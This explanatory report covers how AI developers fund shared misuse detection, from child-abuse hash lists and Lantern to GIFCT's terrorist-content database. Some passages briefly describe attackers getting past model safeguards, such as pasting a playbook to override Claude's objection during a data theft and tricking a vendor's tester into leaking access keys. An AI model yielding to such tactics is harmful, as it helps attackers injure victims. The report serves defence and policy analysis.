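# Who Pays for Shared Misuse Detection Across AI Developers

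## What developers share to detect misuse, and why it tends to be underfunded

AI developers try to detect when people use their models to cause harm, such as by writing malware, running scams or making sexual images of children. Each developer can monitor only its own customers, but the same offenders turn up at many companies, so developers have begun to share some of what they find. A shared detection asset is a resource that several organisations use to detect misuse, such as a database, a classifier (a model that labels text or files as harmful or not) or a feed of warnings about attackers. Somebody has to pay to build these assets and keep them current, and companies that pay nothing often benefit too.

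### Hash lists, classifiers and threat-intelligence exchanges

The simplest asset to share is a hash list. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that software computes from a file, so that a company can recognise the file later without storing it or sending it to anyone. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children gives online platforms hashes of known child abuse images. When a reviewer at one company confirms that an image is illegal, the company submits its hash to the list, and other companies download the update and check every new upload against it. An ordinary hash changes completely when someone crops or resizes the picture, so many lists include perceptual hashes, which change only a little. The software reports a match when two hashes differ by less than a set threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.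 Hash lists leave a large gap for AI developers because they cover only files that somebody has already found, and a model can keep generating new ones.

Classifiers fill part of that gap because they can label material that nobody has seen before. One example is Meta's Llama Guard, which anyone can download and run in front of a chatbot. Each company runs its own copy on its own traffic, so a flag at one company stays there unless the staff decide to tell someone. The classifier's maker hears about mistakes only from users who report them.

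Developers use threat-intelligence exchanges to share information about attackers. Much of this is threat indicators, technical clues such as an internet address, a pattern of account behaviour or the hash of a malicious file. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, runs an exchange for its members. Under a March 2025 agreement, members share jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), information about possible attackers and findings about dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

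An alert in such an exchange usually passes through a middleman. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the process in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025). After a company reports what it has seen, CISA staff sort the report by urgency, check it, remove identifying details, add what they know from other reports and pass the result on. A colour code, the Traffic Light Protocol, sets how widely recipients may circulate it. CISA asks senders for addresses, domains, file hashes, times of activity, the prompt that worked, the model's response and how confident they are. The playbook covers only cybersecurity and leaves out risks to human life and health, so a developer that spots someone asking how to grow a pathogen needs a different channel.

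### One attacker, several providers

A break-in at Mexican government agencies shows what a company misses when it looks only at its own logs. The intrusions began in December 2025. They lasted about a month according to Claims Journal (2026), and until mid-February according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026). Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found that a hacker had used Anthropic's Claude to look for weaknesses, write attack scripts and automate the theft of 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. (The national electoral institute, one of the bodies on Gambit's list of victims, said it had found no breach.)

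Claude at first objected, saying that instructions to delete logs were a red flag. The hacker stopped arguing and pasted in a detailed playbook, which got past the safeguards. When Claude ran into difficulties, the hacker asked OpenAI's ChatGPT how to move between machines inside a network, which credentials would open which systems, and how likely detection was. Gambit says ChatGPT answered, but OpenAI says it had spotted the hacker's attempts to break its rules and that its tools refused them.

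Questions about moving through a network are routine in security testing but suspicious alongside a transcript of a theft in progress. That transcript was in Anthropic's logs, where OpenAI could not see it. Gambit found the Claude conversations publicly accessible online and got in touch, and both companies have since banned the accounts. Gambit published the research on the day it announced $61 million in investment, so it had its own reasons for doing the work.

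In an earlier case, developers did share information. In spring 2025 Anthropic exposed a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation, which Security Boulevard covered in *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). OpenAI's investigators read Anthropic's report and recognised an actor whose earlier operation, "A2Z", they had shut down in 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) credits its peers' "timely and detailed reporting" for the connection. Anthropic had paid for the investigation, and OpenAI, like every other reader, got the results for free. Such overlaps seem to be common. In the cases OpenAI found, attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and then carried out the plan with other models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

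Warnings also need to reach other developers quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal, whom the company tracks as GTG-50020, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its access keys for several AI providers. The criminal then used the same infrastructure to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, adapting one successful method slightly for each target. A warning from the first victim could have helped the others if it had reached them within hours. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that a coordinated exchange would provide this benefit by letting each developer see attack patterns that others have observed.

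### What a shared detector costs

The first step is to build the classifier or exchange. Building a classifier involves writing the policy, collecting and labelling examples, and training the model. Building an exchange is mostly a matter of setting rules and creating the technical infrastructure for sharing. According to its *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum spent the year after its 2025 agreement designing protocols and policies for what members could share.

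Misuse detectors need continual updating because attackers adapt to them. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. OpenAI describes a simpler case in which a scam network asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after months of public discussion had made them a supposed sign of AI writing. A detector can quickly become less effective if nobody updates it, which is a problem when donors prefer to fund new projects.

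The developer using a shared tool pays most of the cost of running it. Comparing hashes takes almost no computing power, but a classifier that runs on every prompt and answer uses a noticeable amount, and a small developer pays for that even if the classifier was free.

Human review is harder to economise on. OpenAI reports that a meaningful share of the threat activity it sees consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translating a text or building a website. Indicators can also mislead. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a criminal who used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls. Amazon warned that matching on indicators alone would have limited effect, because legitimate security testers use the same tools. When attackers use stolen access keys, their activity appears under the name of the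 keys' rightful owner. If one company shares an indicator without checking it, several others may cut off an innocent customer.

AI developers also risk an antitrust investigation if they share information, because they are competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes copying the US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. The Act itself only partly helps AI developers because, as CISA explains, it covers AI-related information only if that information qualifies as a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

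Admitting a new member means vetting it, signing a contract and connecting its systems, and adds another place where secrets can leak. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with outsiders, starting with other frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models), so small developers would have to wait.

Building a shared detector costs the same whether two companies use it or two hundred, and updating it costs nearly the same. The costs of review and admission, however, grow with the number of members.

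### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson described goods that one person can consume without leaving less for anyone else. The usual definition of a public good also requires that nobody can exclude people who don't pay. National defence is the standard example. Samuelson showed that a society should keep buying such a good until the last unit's combined benefit to all users equals its cost. A single buyer, who counts only their own benefit, stops much sooner.

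James Buchanan's 1965 theory of clubs covers goods that a group can share while excluding outsiders, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone else's share of the bill, and the club should keep admitting people until the crowding outweighs the saving. A database does not get crowded, but the need to vet members and the risk of leaks are similar reasons to limit the size of an exchange that handles sensitive material.

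A published threat report or a freely downloadable classifier is a public good, while a hash list behind a membership contract is a club good. The difference often lies in the terms of access rather than in the information, so whoever runs the asset can choose which kind of good it is, and that choice affects who pays.

Free-riding means benefiting from a shared asset without contributing to it. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that members of a large group will usually fail to pay for something they all want unless somebody compels them or gives payers a benefit that others do not get. AI developers may have an unusually strong common interest in preventing disasters, because a disaster at one of them could turn the public against all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges this interest but still finds a "classic free-rider problem" among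 self-interested firms, along with the difficulties of building trust between competitors and complying with antitrust law. A developer that spends nothing on preventing a disaster still benefits from the public trust that other developers' spending helps preserve.

### A worked example

Suppose ten developers share a misuse detector, and every $1 spent on it is worth $0.30 to each of them. (These numbers are invented; nobody has good measurements of the real ones.) A developer that spends $1 gets back $0.30, a net loss of $0.70, while the ten together gain $3, or $2 after the cost. No developer therefore has a reason to spend the money, even though the group would benefit.

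It does not help if others pay. The table gives one developer's result, depending on how many of the other nine contribute 1 each.

| Others who pay | Result if it pays 1 | Result if it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| 9 | +2.0 | +2.7 |

Paying leaves the developer 0.7 worse off in every row. All ten developers face the same table, so they end up in the top right cell with nothing, although each could have had 2.0.

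If the group can lock out non-payers, the ten developers split each 1 of spending, so each pays 0.1 and gains 0.3. A developer that refuses gets nothing, so paying becomes the better choice. But a small developer for whom the detector is worth only 0.05 will not pay 0.1, and it stays outside even though including it would cost the others very little. A fee of 0.04 would bring it in, which is the argument for scaling fees to size.

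If one of the ten were instead a large firm that gained 1.2 from every 1 spent, it would come out 0.2 ahead even if it paid alone, so it would pay. The other nine would each gain 0.3 for free, or 2.7 in total. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" and noted that its small members tend to exploit the large one.

The detector is still underfunded when one large firm pays for it. Suppose each additional 1 of spending brings slightly smaller gains than the last, and the gains shrink by the same proportion for every firm. The large firm stops spending when its own gain from another 1 has fallen from 1.2 to 1.0. At that point, another 1 would still bring 0.25 to each of the other nine firms and 3.25 to the group as a whole, but nobody spends it.

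### Total effort, best effort and the weakest member

The example so far has assumed that contributions add up, but they need not. Jack Hirshleifer set out the alternatives in 1983, and economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied them to computer security, illustrating them with a city under siege. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work counts, which is called total effort. If the enemy will come over the lowest stretch, only the weakest builder matters. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest counts, which is called best effort.

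In Varian's model, each party chooses an effort *x*, which costs *c* per unit, and receives a value *v* if the system holds. The probability *P* that the system holds rises with the combined effort *F*, so a party's expected payoff is *P*(*F*)·*v* − *c*·*x*. For two parties, *F* is the sum of their efforts, the larger effort, or the smaller effort, depending on the case.

When protection depends on total effort, the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and everyone else rides free, just as the large firm did above. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) cites a similar split in a network model of public goods, where some users exert full effort and the others none. Varian adds that the party doing the work may not be the one that could do it at the lowest cost, and that among identical parties, the efficient amount of effort rises as more of them join while the actual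 amount stays the same. If the parties move in turn, the result is the same or worse, because an early mover can sometimes leave the work to the next.

When safety depends on the best effort, the model gives the same result, with one party paying. When it depends on the weakest member, the party with the lowest ratio of value to cost sets the level for all, since extra effort by anyone else is wasted. That party cannot ride free in the ordinary sense, because doing less lowers its own safety too. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) supports this with experiments in which people rode free least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games.

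A hash list depends mainly on total effort, because every newly confirmed file makes the list longer, whoever found it, although two companies that submit the same file add only one entry. Classifiers are closer to best effort, because ten mediocre ones do not add up to a good one and a developer can use the best one available. The funding question for a classifier is therefore whether any single builder has enough reason to release a good one and maintain it.

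In an exchange, gathering intelligence depends on the members' total effort, since each company sees attackers that others miss. Keeping that intelligence secret depends on the weakest member, because a single leak can show attackers what the defenders look for. How much an exchange hinders attackers may also depend on the weakest provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and that the wider effort used AI models running on the operators' own computers, which an exchange's membership rules would not cover.

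Shared detection can help even before every provider joins, because attackers do not treat models as interchangeable. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and failed, even though many other models were free to download. Keeping such attackers away from the strongest models has some value even if they can still use weaker ones.

The distinction also affects what a government should require. In Varian's model, a fine on the party that can prevent failure most cheaply works when protection depends on total effort. When protection depends on the weakest member, a minimum standard of care works better, with liability only for those who fall below it. For AI, this favours compulsory contributions where developers' efforts add up, and a minimum standard for every developer where one careless firm can undo the others' work.

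### Who could pay

There are seven sources of support, and each deals with free-riding differently. Founders pay when they gain enough to act alone or in a small group, as Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube did when they started a shared database of terrorist content. Dues, which the Frontier Model Forum charges its members, depend on being able to exclude firms that don't pay. Governments can pay out of taxes, and for years the US federal government helped to fund the MS-ISAC, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center that warns state and local authorities of cyberattacks. A levy is the closest to Olson's compulsion, because firms cannot escape it by leaving. The equivalent centre in the North American electricity industry is funded this way.

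Philanthropic donors support ROOST, a non-profit that maintains open safety tools, and don't try to prevent free-riding because they want people to use the tools without paying. Vendors give away detection tools when doing so helps the rest of their business or their reputation. For example, Microsoft donates PhotoDNA, its software for matching child abuse images. Groups can also require members to contribute data. Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, must contribute threat information in order to receive it. This rule suits companies that see many attacks, but a small developer with little to report may find it harder to meet than a fee.

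## Child abuse image hashes: grants, fees scaled to size and donated software

Hash lists of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) are the longest-running shared detection assets that AI developers use. Two non-profits maintain the best-known lists. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) gets most of its income from US taxpayers. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it, is funded mostly by companies' membership fees. Many companies compare images against the lists with PhotoDNA, software that Microsoft gives away.

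### From an image to a match

In 2009, Microsoft and Hany Farid, then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, software that produces perceptual hashes of pictures. It converts a picture to greyscale and shrinks it to a standard size, so changes in colour or resolution have little effect. It then divides the picture into a grid and measures how sharply the brightness changes within each cell, which produces a hash of 144 numbers. A program compares two pictures by calculating how far apart their numbers are. The hash contains no picture, but it still needs protection, because in 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network that could recover blurry, sometimes recognisable thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes.

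A picture usually reaches NCMEC's list through the CyberTipline, where companies and the public report suspected child exploitation. NCMEC's analysts label the file with what it shows and the children's approximate ages. They review an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the shared list, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. A company that finds a match among its users' uploads removes the file and reports it to NCMEC.

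NCMEC uses the same technique to reduce its own staff's workload. Companies sent it 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 48% were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 28% were unique. Its systems recognise files that analysts have already labelled, so analysts can focus on newer ones, which may show a child who is still in danger.

The IWF relies less on companies' reports. It takes tips from the public, including children, but its analysts also search the web, and they found 63% of the reports it assessed in 2024. That year they reviewed about 1.26 million images and videos and judged 734,048 of them criminal, according to IWF's *Trustees' Annual Report & Accounts* (2025). At the end of 2024 its list held nearly 2.9 million hashes. NCMEC's list is longer, with 12.1 million at the end of 2025, but a company has some reason to use both because the two organizations collect material differently.

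### Who pays for the two lists

NCMEC received $50.3 million in government contracts and grants in 2024, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 358767*, which reproduces data from the federal audit. Its total revenue that year was $64.5 million, according to the tax filing data in ProPublica's *National Center For Missing And Exploited Children*. Government therefore provided about 78% of its revenue, and nearly all of that money was federal. In 2025 government funding rose slightly to $51.7 million, according to ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407397* (2026).

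The rest comes mainly from donors. NCMEC's *Financial Statements* for 2023 list $10.8 million in gifts of cash and other financial assets and $7.5 million in donated goods and services, alongside $50.2 million from government. Amazon gives NCMEC millions of dollars in cloud-computing credits, and NCMEC used the company's support in 2025 to process reports more efficiently.

The grants also pay for work unrelated to hashes, such as the search for missing children. Of the $68.1 million NCMEC spent in 2023, $21.7 million went to child exploitation cases. The accounts give no separate cost for the hash list, which is largely a by-product of reviewing reports. A new body that wanted only the list would still have to pay for the reviewing.

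NCMEC depends heavily on its largest funder, the US Justice Department. In September 2025 the department invited it to apply for a grant of up to $42,976,147 and expected to make a single award, according to HigherGov's *OJJDP FY25 National Center for Missing and Exploited Children* (2025). NCMEC had no competitors for the grant, whose maximum equals two-thirds of its 2024 revenue.

The IWF's income is about a seventh as large and comes mostly from industry.

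| Source of IWF income, year to March 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Membership subscriptions | £4.86m | 69% |
| Nominet, which runs the .uk domain registry | £0.80m | 11% |
| UK Home Office | £0.53m | 7% |
| Other grants, partnerships, gifts and investment income | £0.87m | 12% |

The IWF's fees depend on a company's sector and size, ranging from just over £1,000 a year to more than £90,000, and can rise with inflation, according to its *Fees*. The IWF had 210 members in March 2025, and the average fee works out at roughly £23,000. As in the worked example above, scaled fees can bring in small companies that a flat fee would keep out.

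Members help to set the fees but do not control the charity. They can nominate representatives to a Funding Council, which elects three of the eleven trustees. The chair and six others are independent. The companies that pay therefore have a say in how the IWF spends their money, but they lack a majority that could, for instance, vote to leave awkward material off the list.

The IWF can also plan further ahead than an organisation that waits for an annual grant. It aims to hold enough in reserve to run its hotline and essential support for a year. It also built up surpluses before the UK's Online Safety Act, which requires online services to tackle illegal content, took effect. It drew on those savings to develop new services, and in the year to March 2025 it spent £96,000 more than it brought in.

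### What small companies pay

Image Intercept, one of the new services, lets smaller companies and start-ups check images against the IWF's list for free. Larger companies have to become members. NCMEC's list is free to qualifying companies of any size, and Microsoft offers PhotoDNA free to approved organisations. A small AI developer can therefore get both the hashes and the software to use them for free.

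Few companies seem to take up the offer. More than 2,000 are registered to report to the CyberTipline and just over 300 did so in 2025, but only 78 were using NCMEC's hash list at the end of that year. Some of the others may use a different list or a vendor, and many may not handle images at all. The price of the list cannot be what deters companies, but they also need engineers to connect the system and staff who can bear to check the matches.

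Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology to protect children, sells a product called Safer that does some of this work for companies. Safer combines hash matching with a classifier that scores images not on any hash list, and includes tools for reviewing and reporting what it finds. Customers pay Thorn to maintain the system. Companies that don't pay can still get hashes from NCMEC but have to do more of the work themselves. Amazon also gives Thorn cloud credits that help to run Safer, so a large company is subsidising a tool that smaller ones buy.

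Paying for software does not remove a company's legal duties, and the law also affects what the lists can contain.

### What US law requires and allows

US law requires an online provider that becomes aware of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to the CyberTipline. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to the online enticement of children and to child sex trafficking. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence, or up to $600,000 if it has fewer than 100 million monthly users.

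The duty begins only when the provider knows about the material. The statute does not require companies to monitor their users, search for abuse or use NCMEC's hash list. A constitutional reason for keeping scanning voluntary is that courts might treat scans required by the government as government searches, which generally need a warrant, and exclude the evidence from trials.

The law also allows NCMEC to pass hashes and other identifying details from reports to providers, but not the images themselves. Providers may use these details only to stop child exploitation. Because possessing the images is a crime, companies cannot simply pool the files and review them together. An organisation with legal permission to hold the images, such as NCMEC, has to do this for them.

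AI developers already make many reports, including 126,597 from OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. But many reports from AI companies are of little use. NCMEC named a dozen companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offence took place. Four of them provide AI services: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and X.AI. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and X.AI in early 2026.

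### Lantern and its funders

Hashes identify files, so they don't help a company recognise an offender who was banned elsewhere and now uses different pictures. The Tech Coalition, an association of technology companies that work on child safety, launched Lantern in 2023 to let companies warn each other about such people. Participants can share hashes, links, the code words that offenders use, and reports of behaviour such as repeated attempts to contact children or to move a conversation to another app.

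Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* explains that a company receiving a signal has to investigate it under its own rules before acting. Lantern does not close accounts automatically. A human rights assessment of the programme by the consultancy BSR also found that participants are expected to review signals by hand. Investigating each signal makes the exchange slower and more expensive to use than a hash list, but a suspicious message is much easier to misread than a confirmed image.

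Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* describes a case in which signals from the streaming service Twitch helped Meta identify someone in the UK who was coercing several children into producing abuse images. The suspect held a position of trust at a children's football academy, and police made an arrest after Meta reported the case.

Lantern relies on dues and gifts in kind. Tech Coalition members pay dues at several levels, and those at the highest level receive a permanent seat on the coalition's board, according to its membership terms. Meta supplied the technology, ThreatExchange, a platform it developed for sharing security information. Meta's *Lantern program protecting children online* (2023) describes the company as a founding member. This saved Lantern the cost of building its own system, but Lantern would have to find a replacement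 if Meta stopped supporting it.

Amazon sits on the boards of both NCMEC and the Tech Coalition, and OpenAI takes part in Lantern. OpenAI and Google also contribute staff and tools. At a two-day event that OpenAI hosted in 2026, engineers from both companies helped other Tech Coalition members try their classifiers, and Meta ran a session on Lantern. Three companies connected to Lantern's programming interface for the first time, according to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026). The IWF offers a membership for companies that provide generative AI models.

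Lantern's participants do not all contribute equally. At the end of 2025 it had 31 participants, but only 23 met the Coalition's criteria for engagement, up from 12 a year earlier, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but do not send them. This apparent free-riding may do little harm, because a payment company that closes an extortionist's account helps all the other participants even if it never sends a signal.

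The benefits are hard to measure. Companies shared nearly a million signals in 2025, and these contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, according to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*. That is about one action for every thirteen signals, compared with closer to one for every four in the period before 2025. The comparison is rough because one signal can lead to several actions, but it suggests that the number of signals is a poor measure of success. About 5,000 of the 2025 signals concerned AI, seventeen times as many as the year before but only around 0.5% of the total.

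The Tech Coalition also provides free tools and guidance to non-members through its Pathways programme. It had 60 members in 2025, and 80 other companies used Pathways that year, according to its *2025 Transparency report*.

### Cleaning training data

AI developers also use hash lists to find abuse images in training data. Developers train image models on huge collections of pictures from the web, some of which show real abuse, and training on those pictures may make a model better at generating more of them. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, contained links to more than a thousand confirmed abuse images. LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, withdrew it. In 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other child-protection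 organisations. LAION gives its datasets away and could hardly have confirmed the images itself.

A developer can also check training data against the lists before training a model, then delete and report any matches. Amazon reported so many matches this way that it distorted the national statistics. CyberTipline reports connected to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC. Amazon's AI division made 1.1 million of the 2025 reports.

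Amazon had found known pictures of real victims in data it was considering for training, but many people took the early figures as evidence of a large volume of AI-generated abuse material. The company told reporters that about 99.97% of its reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* attributes this misreading to NCMEC's reporting form, which had a single "Generative AI" checkbox for very different situations. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society had suspected that the number was misleading, but neither the press nor NCMEC had explained it.

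NCMEC could do little with the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, said that Amazon had provided "very little to almost no information" about where the images came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon replied that scanning training data cannot produce the detail that a consumer service can. That is partly true, since a picture in a dataset has no customer account attached. But Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports that the company did not disclose its sources. A web address would at least have let NCMEC ask the site's host to remove the picture.

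The remaining 2025 reports give a better idea of how offenders use AI. More than 182,000 involved people who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI-generated abuse material. Companies other than Amazon sent more than 12,000 reports about material in training data, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*.

The episode also shows how a shared asset can shift costs between its users. Amazon paid for its own scanning, but NCMEC had to process every report. If several developers did the same and sent equally thin reports, taxpayers would pay for much of the extra work unless the developers gave NCMEC money or sent better information.

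### Pictures that no list contains

Even a perceptual hash cannot match a newly generated picture of a known victim to existing ones, because different pictures of the same person have very different hashes. A threshold loose enough to match them would also flag a huge number of innocent pictures.

NCMEC and the IWF can add a generated picture to their lists after somebody finds it, which stops people from recirculating it. NCMEC has labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse since 2023. But an offender can generate a replacement in seconds at almost no cost. NCMEC's analysts have to look at each file at least three times before they list it, so they could not keep up even with more money for reviewers.

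Hashes help even less when the abuse is in text. Someone who asks a chatbot how to gain a child's trust, or tries to persuade an image model to produce CSAM, has uploaded no file. To stop the model from answering, a developer has to judge the request itself.

For these reasons, developers combine hash matching with classifiers. A classifier gives each image or message a score, and staff check those above a chosen level. Thorn's classifier scores images. Google's Content Safety API can work from a numerical summary of a picture, which the company using it calculates on its own computers, so the picture never has to leave them. All six companies that tried the API at the 2026 event did so successfully.

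A good classifier of this kind is hard to build because training it requires real examples, which few organisations may lawfully hold. Outsiders also struggle to check its accuracy, although the non-profit ROOST has studied the accuracy of child-safety detection. A false alarm can lead a company to report an innocent parent to the police over a family photograph, whereas a hash match can be traced to a file that an analyst has already confirmed.

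### Would the system work for other kinds of misuse?

These lists may have survived because CSAM is illegal everywhere and companies must report it. If both conditions are essential, the system is a poor model for most AI misuse, which meets neither.

Because the material is illegal, companies avoid most of the arguments about what belongs on the list, which have been much harder to settle for the shared database of terrorist content. Almost every company also has a reason to want the material gone. But the law does not settle every case. The IWF removes non-photographic material, such as drawings, only from British servers, presumably because other countries have different rules. NCMEC also asks platforms to review some images of identified victims that may not be illegal, and the platforms decide what to do under their own terms.

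Compulsory reporting explains less. It gives NCMEC a steady supply of new files for free, much as the Cyber Threat Alliance gets data from its members by contract. After the REPORT Act extended the duty to child sex trafficking, reports of that crime rose by 323% in a year. But the duty does not require anyone to use the hash list, and Amazon's reports showed that it does not guarantee useful information. It also provides no funding, which depends on Congress.

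The IWF is the best evidence that a shared list can work without a legal duty to report. For almost all of its history, British law did not require companies to report CSAM, yet they joined and paid. Its subscription income grew by 9% in the year to March 2025. Members may have joined as much to protect themselves from prosecution and scandal as to detect CSAM, but that motive does not depend on a reporting rule. Lantern is also voluntary, and some of the behaviour its participants report would not be a crime on its own.

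AI developers could therefore use other parts of the system that do not require a criminal ban, such as government funding for human reviewers and fees that rise with a company's size. They would find it harder to agree on what to look for. An analyst can confirm that an image shows the abuse of a child by looking at it, but a question about breaking into a network may come from a criminal or from someone whose job is to test the network's security.

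## The terrorist content hash database: from founders' money to compulsory dues

Terrorist material is harder to define than child abuse images, because governments have never agreed on what terrorism is and the same video can be propaganda in one post and news in another. Technology companies still share a database of hashes of such material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that they fund and govern. Its founders paid for everything at first. GIFCT then asked other members for donations, and in 2025 it made dues compulsory.

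### From four founders to 39 members

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up GIFCT as a joint project in 2017, when groups such as ISIS were using their services to spread propaganda. In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and live-streamed the attack. Viewers repeatedly uploaded the video, often slightly edited, and Facebook alone removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. That September the founders announced that they would turn GIFCT into an independent non-profit with its own staff, according to GIFCT's *About*. They made the announcement at an event led by the New Zealand prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

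GIFCT had 33 members at the end of 2024. Seven joined and one left in 2025, which made 39, and by November 2026 there were 44, according to GIFCT (2026). The total seems to count services rather than owners, because GIFCT's *Membership* lists Facebook and Instagram next to Meta, and LinkedIn and GitHub next to Microsoft, so fewer than 44 separate companies can share the cost.

### How a hash gets into the database

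When staff at a member company find a terrorist video on their service, they compute its hash and attach labels. According to GIFCT, the labels describe the type of content, any terrorist group behind it and the behaviour it shows. The hash must fit GIFCT's taxonomy, which lists what the database may contain, and it includes no information about the user who posted the video.

Other members check uploads against the database. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* describes a process in which a human reviews any upload that matches, and the company then applies its own rules. Adding a hash never automatically removes anything from another member's service. But GIFCT does not dictate how members use the hashes, so each company decides how carefully to check matches.

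The taxonomy originally covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which meant al-Qaeda, ISIS and their affiliates. In 2019 GIFCT added recordings that attackers make of their own violence. After a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos and links to pages that host terrorist material, partly to correct counterterrorism's disproportionate focus on Islamist groups.

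At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item. GIFCT had reported the same number of items a year earlier, although members added about 123,500 hashes during 2025. Most of the new hashes were therefore probably for altered copies of material that the database already covered.

Altered copies of the footage are a large part of the problem after an attack. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) reports that Twitch stopped the live stream of a racist shooting in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes in May 2022. The database still holds 46,280 hashes connected with that attack, along with 90,772 for Christchurch and 119,764 for a killing in Udaipur, India, whose perpetrators released a video.

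GIFCT creates a label for such footage when it activates its emergency procedure, the Incident Response Framework. It activated the framework 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024, but only two of those activations led to hash sharing. In the others, GIFCT mainly sent members information about the attack and the attacker.

### What a company must do to join

GIFCT does not require applicants to be a certain size or to contribute a certain number of hashes. It has six criteria:

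1. The company's public policies prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity.
2. Users can report content and appeal against the company's decisions.
3. The company uses automated moderation tools or is willing to explore them.
4. It regularly publishes data on how much content it removes.
5. It publicly commits to human rights under the United Nations principles for business, and explains how they apply to its moderation.
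6. It works with civil society groups that challenge violent extremism.

Large companies already meet most of these criteria. A start-up may have no appeals process and may never have published a transparency report, so GIFCT helps applicants qualify. Its staff compare an applicant's policies with the criteria, recommend changes and help draft them. They also search the applicant's service for terrorist content. After a human rights review, GIFCT, its members and its board confirm the new member, which continues to receive free advice.

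GIFCT relied on outside partners for much of this work until 2025, when it brought the work in-house as the Membership Advisory Program. The consultancy BSR still helped with human rights reviews for five companies that year. Six platforms made a public human rights commitment that year, and three published their first transparency report.

The criteria make the database safer to share, since a user whose post is wrongly matched can at least appeal. They also make each new member more expensive to admit, and the accounts give some idea of the added cost.

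### Running the database is cheap

| GIFCT's accounts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Member support | $1,117,713 | $1,226,367 |
| Administration and operations | $967,692 | $879,937 |
| Academic research network | $489,000 | $391,669 |
| Events and work with outside groups | $366,538 | $347,193 |
| Incident response and hash database | $183,753 | $215,588 |
| Working groups | $119,960 | $115,642 |
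| Fundraising | $61,074 | $62,827 |
| **Total expenses** | **$3,305,731** | **$3,239,223** |
| **Contributions received** | **$3,207,500** | **$3,760,921** |

The database and the emergency procedure together cost $215,588 in 2025, less than 7% of GIFCT's spending. Member support cost nearly six times as much. Divided among 39 members, the database and emergency procedure cost about $5,500 per member, and member support cost about $31,400.

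The database is cheap partly because members do the expensive work. Their moderators find the videos, judge them and compute the hashes, and the cost of their time doesn't appear in GIFCT's accounts. NCMEC, by contrast, pays its own analysts to review files. An AI exchange with a budget like GIFCT's would need members with their own moderators.

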